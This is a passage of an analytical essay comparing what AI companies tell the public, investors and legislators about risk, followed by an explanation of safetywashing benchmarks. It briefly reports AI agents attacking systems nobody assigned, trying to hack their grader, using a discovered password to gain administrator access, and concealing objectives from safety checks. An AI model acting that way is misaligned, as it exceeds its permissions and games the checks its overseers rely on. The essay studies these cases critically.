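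Yet Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Most viewers would call even a 10% chance very high. If his estimate had fallen, he could have said so in the interview. Otherwise, he left viewers with a more optimistic view than his own.

### Amodei's call to slow down

A few days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that includes this sentence in bold type: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

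Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to control the results, so companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The second was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

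Amodei changed his mind openly. He wrote that calls to slow down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He then explained what had convinced him since, so even readers who disagree with him can see what changed.

What he promised is narrower than the sentence in bold. The plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's.
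- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and that a coordinated slowdown would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. So the "we" in "we must slow" means the industry. This is clear from the full essay, but someone who saw only the bold sentence in a headline would probably think Anthropic had decided to slow down.

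Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. The release confirms that the narrow reading of the essay was right, but it broke no promise in the essay. A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone, for the reasons that made Pellam's eight weeks of testing so expensive. LessWrong user rahulxyz (2026) therefore goes too far in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* by taking releases like this one as evidence that people should ignore whatever the labs say about risk.

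Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, compared the essay with what Anthropic was telling investors at about the same time, which included talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. An agreed limit would presumably hurt the leader less than it would hurt the companies trying to catch up.

### What Anthropic told investors

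On 26 October Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must give the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of its risk section at about 69,800 words. That is more than four times the length of the same section in Meta's filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's.

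Anthropic warned in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people within its own organisation share this concern. Much of the rest is more specific:

- Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant flaws in its successors.
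- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become worse at measuring how well aligned they are.
- Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access and then changed settings. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.
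- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

*Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) also quotes the company's admission that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred".

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was nonetheless unimpressed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he thought that Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claimed it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

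| | Coxon's posts, September | Amodei's essay, September | Prospectus, September draft and October filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | A swarm of agents might take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Slowing down | Companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" | "We must slow the pace", but mostly together with others | Frequent releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (draft) |
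| Self-improving AI | His reason for leaving | Companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic loses to its rivals without it |

The difference on catastrophe is one of emphasis. The essay is much more urgent, because Amodei gave a date and described how the disaster might happen. But the phrase "existential risks to humanity" is stronger than anything in his example of the hijacked internet.

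The statements about slowing down are compatible, although they sound contradictory. In a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed in late September, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as part of staying at the frontier, and said that new models drive its revenue. Amodei had asked for a slower pace across the industry and promised to keep building models in the meantime. Still, an investor would hardly guess from the draft alone that the chief executive had just called slowing down a necessity, and the release schedule might surprise a citizen who had read only the essay.

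Self-improvement is the hardest of the three to reconcile. "If at all" suggests that the right amount might be none, but a company that expects to lose without self-improvement has more or less decided to pursue it. Carpenter, who is hostile to Anthropic and read the filing independently of Mowshowitz, also thought it presented self-improvement as essential because of competitors and China.

The two documents could be consistent if Anthropic believes that it must automate its research while its rivals do, but that everyone would be better off under a common limit. Amodei seems to hold something like this view. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law impose speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement, which leaves room for the partial kind. Even on that reading, each document gives only half of the position. If the chief executive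 is asking Congress to restrict what the company calls the core of its plan, a buyer of the shares ought to know.

The dates make a change of mind unlikely. Amodei urged caution about self-improvement in September, the company filed its plan in October, and Amodei urged limits again in November.

### Does the filing play down the danger?

Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus needs to be checked against the law as well as the text. American securities rules require every company that sells shares to describe the important risks of investing in it. Because buyers can sue if the company leaves one out, and nobody is likely to sue over an excessive warning, lawyers include every risk they can think of.

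This weakens the case for treating the warning as unusual candour. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) argues that the warning is there because the law requires it. Anthropic would have had trouble leaving it out, since its own researchers were publicly giving odds on such risks. The length of the risk section is even weaker evidence of candour. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, filed 50,400 words of risks, though the best-known fears about quantum computers concern encryption. Meta's much shorter list dates from 2012.

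But the law also explains some of the flatness that Mowshowitz noticed. Risk factors exist to warn people that they might lose money. The State of AI, a website that discussed the problem before the filing, pointed out that the rules are written as if the worst outcome were financial, and predicted that the lawyers would "translate" talk of extinction. In places, they did. Anthropic wrote that models developing too quickly for its safeguards could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention or damage to its reputation, and "could adversely affect our business". That is a very mild description of losing control of a superhuman machine, but companies write about everything this way in a prospectus.

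Mowshowitz complained that existential risk comes up only briefly, and in the passive voice. His complaint about the grammar is fair. In Nolan's summary, the risk arises particularly if people misuse AI systems, turn them into weapons or let them operate with high autonomy. Anthropic is one of the few organisations that decide how much autonomy to allow, but it doesn't mention itself there. Elsewhere it does name its own models as a possible source of the risk, as in the passage about Claude doing the safety research.

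The filing also includes warnings where the law did not require them. Carpenter found one on page 186, outside the risk section, saying that misaligned systems "could corrupt institutional decision-making or cause large-scale harm". A company that wanted to confine the danger to the risk section would have cut that. "Downplaying the danger quite a lot" therefore seems too strong when the filing is compared with other prospectuses, but it is fair when the filing is compared with Amodei's essay. None of the passages above mentions the chief executive's worry that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet within a year.

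Mowshowitz's point about the willingness to pay is better supported. In the draft, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", said its returns were unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. It did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. It also said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. Amodei gave the public a different account in November, writing that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

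The company tells investors that safety should be profitable, but tells the public that safety has cost it dearly. Both claims may be true of different decisions. The description of its funds as "limited" also needs qualifying. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, although it had committed several times that amount to computing.

One large exception to his reading is Anthropic's dispute with the US military. The company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors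 that its fight over this principle could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, though it may have done so because it had to.

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing people about AI's risks. That same month, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic disclosed that safety had taken up roughly 6% of its research computing during one sample week in July. Effort and computing are different measures, since safety research may take many hours of work but little computing. Still, most people who read "substantial fraction" would expect more than 6% on either measure.

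### Who could make Anthropic slow down

In the S-1, Anthropic presented its unusual structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. There are five classes of common stock, and as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported, only one of them is for sale. The terms stand at the front of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

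- **Class A** is what the public buys, with one vote per share.
- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, whatever anyone else holds.
- **Class T** belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. It lets them choose and remove a majority of the board.
- **Class E** gives employees votes on certain limited matters.
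- **Class N** goes mainly to business partners and has almost no votes.

Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, and the law requires the directors to weigh the public benefit against profit. If Anthropic releases a model too early, its executives cannot plausibly claim that shareholders outvoted them. Investors still have some influence because they can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

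The structure allows Anthropic to put safety first but doesn't require it to. Mowshowitz reads the Trust's terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule it, even though it looks like the stronger safeguard. He also thinks its trustees make it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. So the promise that Anthropic will accept losses for safety depends mainly on seven people, at least until enough of them have left that the Trust can take over.

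Investors do not seem to have minded the warnings or their lack of power. They bought $81.3 billion of shares in November, and the price rose 17% on the first day.

### Google DeepMind on self-improvement

The same method applies to Anthropic's rivals. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

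In an interview on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Those two statements can both be true. Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year, and each point is harder to gain than the last. This year, researchers would have gained only 7 points without AI's help, but with it they gained the usual 10. The index would show no speed-up, yet Kavukcuoglu could truthfully say that AI was responsible for nearly a third of the progress. He was also using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors, whereas Coxon and Amodei use it for a process that could run out of control.

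If Kavukcuoglu's recent gains include the Argon model, he and the October report give different explanations for the same result, unless help from AI somehow counts as organisational investment. Something may also have changed in the few weeks between the two accounts.

On balance this looks like a difference of emphasis that a vague term made worse. Each version suited its occasion, since acceleration makes a risk report less comforting and a product interview more exciting. Google DeepMind could clear this up by estimating how fast the index would have risen without AI's help. The estimate would also be useful because Amodei had told the public in September that this kind of acceleration was starting across the industry.

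### Bills and campaign money

Companies also show what they want through the laws they support and the candidates they fund. But a company can favor safety and still oppose a safety bill, since the bill may be a bad one. An executive's personal donation is evidence of the executive's views, not necessarily the company's.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to consider a federal agency that would license the most powerful models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that such rules should come from the federal government. This is compatible with Altman's testimony, but no federal law was in prospect, so in practice OpenAI's position would have left these developers without a state or federal law.

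In May 2025, however, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". That position is incompatible with licensing and is best described as a change of mind. According to Karpf, he was responding favourably to Amodei's essay by September 2026, which may mean that he has changed his mind again.

The largest campaign donation connected with OpenAI came from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. In 2025 they gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over state laws on AI. OpenAI told its staff in February 2026 that the company itself would not fund such groups. Critics who write that "OpenAI" spent the money are wrong, but Brockman helps to run the company, and his views probably influence it.

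The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million of its own money into state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Meta had also objected to SB 1047. In its published safety framework, Meta says it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". A company can promise to be careful and oppose a law that would require it to be careful without contradicting itself. Of the three companies, Meta probably has the smallest gap between its messages because it has said the least about catastrophe, but this consistency does not mean it is especially safe.

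Anthropic's actions are closer to its rhetoric. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The donation fits what Anthropic says in public, but it is a tiny sacrifice, less than a six-thousandth of the cash that Mowshowitz counted.

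A draft federal bill complicates this account. Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices, and it leaked in October. It contained nothing on pacing the frontier, which Amodei had called essential a month earlier. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put proposals from earlier in the year into legal language, and that the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that congressional offices treat a company's draft as what the company is asking for.

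Both explanations are probably right. Large organisations don't update all their documents in a month, and Amodei's November essay did include speed limits and pacing among five principles for legislation. The gap therefore looks more like a slow change of mind than a private position that conflicts with the public one. The next draft that Anthropic's lobbyists hand out will be better evidence than either explanation.

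A conflict over state law may last longer. When Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, it said the group would oppose federal laws that override state ones, unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The leaked draft would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a rival bill, the Frontier Act, and not clearly better than passing nothing. If he is right, Anthropic was asking Congress for the kind of trade it had funded a campaign group to oppose. The two positions would be consistent if the draft's safeguards were stronger than the state laws they would have replaced.

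## What do companies mean by "safety" in their public documents?

Several researchers have studied companies' public documents to find out what they mean by "safety", some by close reading and some by counting words.

### A close reading of 75 documents

In *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou examined the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose chatbots are among the most widely used. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results per site. By July 2025 they had collected 38 news updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

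They read these using critical discourse analysis, which examines how language gives some people authority and makes certain arrangements seem normal. They labelled what each document discussed, then how it discussed it, and then compared the labels across documents, looking for omissions and other ways to read the same passage. Two of the researchers worked out the labels together on samples, and one then applied them to the whole collection.

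They found that the companies spread responsibility widely. OpenAI declares that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", Anthropic writes that "we can't do this work alone", and Google wants guidance from governments and warns users against trusting AI too much. The documents are much vaguer about accountability, meaning who must explain and answer for harm that has already happened. Google did address legal liability, advising governments to be cautious about new rules because the wrong ones "might place unfair blame".

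The companies also describe safety as something they manage through their own committees and policies. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was "responsible for making recommendations", and its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic asked for regulation that was "as surgical as possible". De and colleagues see a pattern in which companies invite others to take part but resist outside constraint. In the same documents, though, the companies support some enforceable rules, such as a duty to publish risk policies and test results.

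Their third finding is that the companies list many dangers, some of them catastrophic, and present these as a reason for continuous testing and gradual release. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," OpenAI writes. De and colleagues think this argument gives companies an excuse for failures. OpenAI's premise is true, as Pellam's honest failure illustrated, but the argument would justify releasing almost any model unless the company also states which test results would stop a release.

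Anthropic compares its testing with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. The comparison is a reasonable argument for testing, but it may reassure readers too much, because outside regulators can close a power station or ground an aircraft.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, used the same method on texts from two rival AI companies. In both, he found a habit he called "qualified acknowledgment", in which a company concedes a real risk but fits it into an optimistic story. Because both companies do this, he suspects the habit comes partly from the position such companies are in.

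Readings like these are hard to prove wrong. Google wrote that for some uses of AI, leaving the standards to companies "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues interpret this as strengthening Google's authority over all the other uses. They may be right, but a claim by Google to authority over every use would also have supported their conclusion.

De and colleagues also started from a broad view of safety that includes inclusion and equal access, so a reader who thinks safety means preventing injury and death will be less troubled by some of the omissions. They acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and that they saw no internal documents. Their collection also mixes pages of different ages, so it can't show much about change over time. For example, one OpenAI page calls GPT-4, which came out in 2023, "our latest model".

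### Ten years of OpenAI's vocabulary

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* is better evidence about change over time. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They also reviewed 180 of its research publications and kept 30 that mentioned ethics. They grouped related words into 75 concepts and counted these year by year. They also used software to find clusters of similar phrases, and read the passages about ethics.

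Only 16 of the 424 OpenAI web articles contain "ethics" or a related word such as "unethical", and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announces a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mention ethics in the text. OpenAI seems to discuss ethics more when writing for academics, since 17% of the research publications use the word, compared with about 4% of the web articles.

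"Safe" and "safety" appear 687 times in the web articles from 2024 alone. The researchers' table lists only seven mentions of ethics that year, but the row for ethics probably counts articles, while the row for safety counts mentions. The ethics figures add up to 16, the number of articles that use the word, even though five of those articles use it more than once. Counting mentions of both would make little difference, since the articles contain at most 26 mentions of ethics over the whole period, compared with 1,688 of safety.

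Raw counts have other problems. A company that publishes more will use most words more often, and mentions of "risk" rose about as steeply as mentions of "safety" between 2023 and 2024. Words can also change meaning. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, but mostly as a technical term for the rule an AI system uses to choose its actions. OpenAI began using it mainly for laws and company rules only later.

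*Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) reports a smaller count, of technical documents from OpenAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Google's Gemini team. The documents mention safety 184 times, ethics four times and human rights not at all. DeepSeek's documents account for only one of the mentions of safety, but for 34 of the 53 mentions of "open" and "openness". Google therefore shares OpenAI's preference for "safety", but DeepSeek does not.

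Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's web articles use "AI safety" to cover concerns such as security, governance and transparency, so a reader who cares about discrimination has to guess whether "safety" includes it. Their evidence for this is better than their evidence for significant ethics washing, which they also claim to have found but their counts don't show. A company that used ethics to improve its reputation would presumably mention ethics often, and OpenAI hardly mentions it.

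Like De and colleagues, they did not compare what the company said with what it did, and they recommend that someone do so. How often OpenAI uses the word "ethics" doesn't show how much it does about problems such as discrimination.

### How the word "safety" came to cover so much

One explanation for the confusion is "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker child. The concept later spread horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as bullying between adults at work, and vertically, to milder cases such as a single unkind act.

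Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the same has happened to "safety". They start from a common engineering definition, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In AI, they say, the word has spread horizontally to injustice, such as biased hiring software, and to the risk that a superintelligent system escapes human control. It has also spread vertically to milder harms, such as a chatbot making someone anxious or lonely.

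Human extinction is an odd example of horizontal creep, because anything that kills everyone harms human health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes people losing the ability to shape their own future, which engineers did not traditionally consider. More seriously, they partly compare two fields, engineering and AI, instead of following one group's usage over time, and "safety" may have had a broad meaning in AI from early on. Their examples also come mostly from governments, institutes and scholars, so they explain the language used around companies better than the language companies use themselves.

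They take no position on whether the change is good or bad overall. A broader concept encourages developers to look for more kinds of harm and can lead them to specify which harm they mean. But it causes quarrels among researchers and may leave the word with little meaning. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that governments had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

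Suppose Pellam announces that its new chatbot is "our safest yet". It could mean any of these:

- The chatbot is less likely to help someone make a biological weapon.
- It is less likely to insult the person using it.
- It gives the right answer more reliably.

A chatbot can improve in one of these ways while getting worse in another. For instance, it could politely explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Making it more reliable would then make it more dangerous, because its instructions would be more likely to work. A system can also hurt people while doing exactly what its designers intended. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers often confuse safety with a system doing what its designers intended.

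Companies choose which issues to call safety. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) put the most capable models and the protection of young people under "Safety", and deepfakes and jobs under "AI resilience". That grouping is sensible, though another company could reasonably count deepfakes as a safety problem.

Researchers also have to choose a definition of safety, and their choice can determine what they find. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the narrow definition that dominates companies' safety frameworks, which covers risks such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Under this definition, most research on social bias counts as "ethics" instead. The paper therefore describes its finding that research on race counts as ethics as "partly true by construction". De and colleagues chose a broad definition, so it is unsurprising that they found the companies' view of safety too narrow.

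### One sentence and what it could mean

An OpenAI page in De and colleagues' collection includes the words "we work to ensure safety is built into our system". Those words could mean at least five different claims, each of which would take quite different evidence to disprove.

| Possible claim | What would show it false |
|---|---|
| Some OpenAI staff work on safety | Nobody has that job |
| Safety work starts early | Project records show that it began only just before release |
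| The model itself avoids harm | Testers switch off the filters around it, and it readily gives dangerous answers |
| The whole service prevents harm | People keep misusing it in ways that OpenAI's filters and account checks should catch |
| The remaining risk is acceptably low | Test results exceed a limit that OpenAI set in advance |

Most of these claims could also be about weapons, insults or wrong answers, so the sentence has more than a dozen possible meanings. "Work to ensure" commits OpenAI only to making an effort, so the company could defend the sentence by showing that some of its staff work on safety, though many readers will probably take it to mean that the service is safe. If OpenAI never set a limit for acceptable risk, no test result could disprove the last claim.

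On the same page, OpenAI writes that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training finished and before releasing it. This is a much better claim, because anyone with access to the project's records could check it. It also complicates the idea that safety was "built in", since the work came after the main training, though developers can still change a model's behaviour a good deal at that stage.

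How much a company has promised often depends on small words. *Silent Revision* (2026) gives the example of a framework that originally said a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) "will be updated" through adversarial testing. A later version said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", a promise that, unlike the first, is almost impossible to break.

Warnings can be just as uninformative. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the documents that come with freely downloadable models often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without naming a test or a known failure. That warning applies to practically every language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

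*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins and Saeri, 2025) examines what OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework demands, requests, encourages or allows. The paper finds that the framework requests testing for only a small minority of AI risks, encourages the release of models with a "Medium" capability for unintentionally enabling severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release models with very dangerous capabilities. OpenAI defines severe harm as more than 1,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

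Their method is useful because it separates what a company has committed to doing from what it hopes to do. The "small minority" is less damning than it sounds because they took their list of risks from a broad catalogue, and a framework meant for catastrophes will leave most of those risks out. A company may also do more than its framework requires, so a permissive framework gives outsiders no guarantee but doesn't show that the company is careless.

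### Missions in legal filings

Companies can rewrite their websites at any time, but their legal filings leave a dated public record. OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and the US tax authority can use that description to judge whether the nonprofit still qualifies for its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the descriptions in the returns for 2016 through 2024.

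| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" and share its plans openly, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2018 | Drops the part about sharing plans |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Adds that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Only one sentence remains, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

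The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim noticed the last change after the 2024 return became public in November 2025. His *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out that the change coincided with OpenAI's move from a nonprofit towards a business more focused on profit. The word "safely" had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. Fortune (2026) wrongly reported that it was in every earlier filing, though all of them mentioned safe AI in some form. Altman signed the 2023 return, OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), in November 2024.

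The short version wasn't new, either, since OpenAI's 2018 Charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), gives the mission in almost the same words. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders had stopped caring about safety, but it did remove two standards that officials could have held the nonprofit to. The standard on financial return was probably the more important, because it is easier to argue in court about money than about whether AI "safely benefits humanity".

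Whether a company's stated purpose includes the word "safety" is weak evidence of how much the company cares about it. Willison (2026) also looked at Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which state the company's public benefit. In 2021 this was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced the second part with humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording mentions safety, but hardly anyone would conclude that Anthropic cared less about it than OpenAI did in 2022.

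Anthropic did mention safety when it went public. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a sentence from its filings that begins "We strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI. A company that says it will "strive" or "work to ensure" something is promising effort. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

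Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares these missions with Google DeepMind's, which is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". The three companies have quite different legal structures, but their mission statements are nearly interchangeable. Lévesque argues that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. That claim is about the companies' conduct, so their mission statements can't settle it.

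## Can a better safety score reflect only a more capable model?

A company's system card usually reports a model's scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments rely partly on such tests in decisions about releasing models, though the tests' validity can be hard to judge.

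Suppose Pellam announces that its new chatbot scores 71% on a truthfulness test, up from 42% for the old one. Both figures are correct. But the test consists of questions about common misconceptions, and the new chatbot gets more of them right because Pellam spent ten times as much on training it, so it knows more in general. Nobody at Pellam worked specifically on truthfulness, and a company with no safety team would have got much the same improvement.

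Pellam's customers do get a more truthful chatbot, but they may be wrong about how much Pellam cares about safety. They may also be wrong about the overall danger, since a chatbot that knows more is also more useful to someone who wants to make a weapon.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) described this problem in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* using three imaginary models. Model B does better than model A on a safety measure and is equally capable, so it is clearly an improvement. Model C also does better than A on that measure, but is more capable in general. C is harder to judge because a more intelligent model may avoid some accidents but can do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika called C's extra ability a "capabilities externality" and advised researchers to report safety and capability together.

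### The capabilities correlation

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worked out how to measure the problem across many models at once. Their method has five steps:

1. Test a group of models on general abilities such as mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge. Put the scores in a table (the "benchmark matrix") with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would count for more than one with closely bunched scores.
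3. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one per test, that makes the weighted sum of the scores vary as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or one could increase the variance forever by using bigger weights.)
4. Work out this weighted sum for each model and call it the model's capabilities score. It works as a measure of general ability because models that are good at one of the tests are usually good at the others.
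5. Give the same models a safety test, scored so that higher means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores.

A Spearman correlation compares only how two scores rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, so their "78.7%" is a correlation of 0.787.

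Here is an invented example with five models, two tests of ability and two of safety.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 45 | −2.1 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.4 | 42 | 52 |
| C | 40 | 65 | 0.4 | 55 | 88 |
| D | 50 | 55 | 0.0 | 40 | 71 |
| E | 70 | 75 | 2.1 | 71 | 60 |

The maths scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, so model A's 10 becomes −1.5. The knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so A's 45 also becomes −1.5. With only two tests whose scores rise together, the weights are always equal, at about 0.71 each. A's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.5 − 1.5), or about −2.1. The first component here accounts for 92.5% of the variance, so one number describes the models' abilities almost as well as two.

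Ranked from least to most capable, the models are A, B, D, C, E. Ranked from least to most truthful, they are A, D, B, C, E. The correlation between two rankings is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Only B and D change rank, by one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation between capability and truthfulness is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into doing something it would normally refuse, S is 20 and the correlation with capability is 0.

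So if Pellam replaces model B with model E, it can expect a much better truthfulness score even if it has done no safety work. The switch alone doesn't give it reason to expect better resistance to jailbreaks.

Five models are too few for a real study, since a random order would give a correlation of 0.9 or more about once in 24 tries. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests of ability. This is much better, although eight of the models were different sizes of Qwen1.5, so the sample has fewer than 26 independent cases.

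### Which safety tests follow capability?

The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among the chat models. Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low, though that cutoff is a judgement call. As examples of higher correlations, they noted that the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and that their own tests of ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

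| What the test is about | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognising everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
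| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Rejecting common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Coping with deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
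| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

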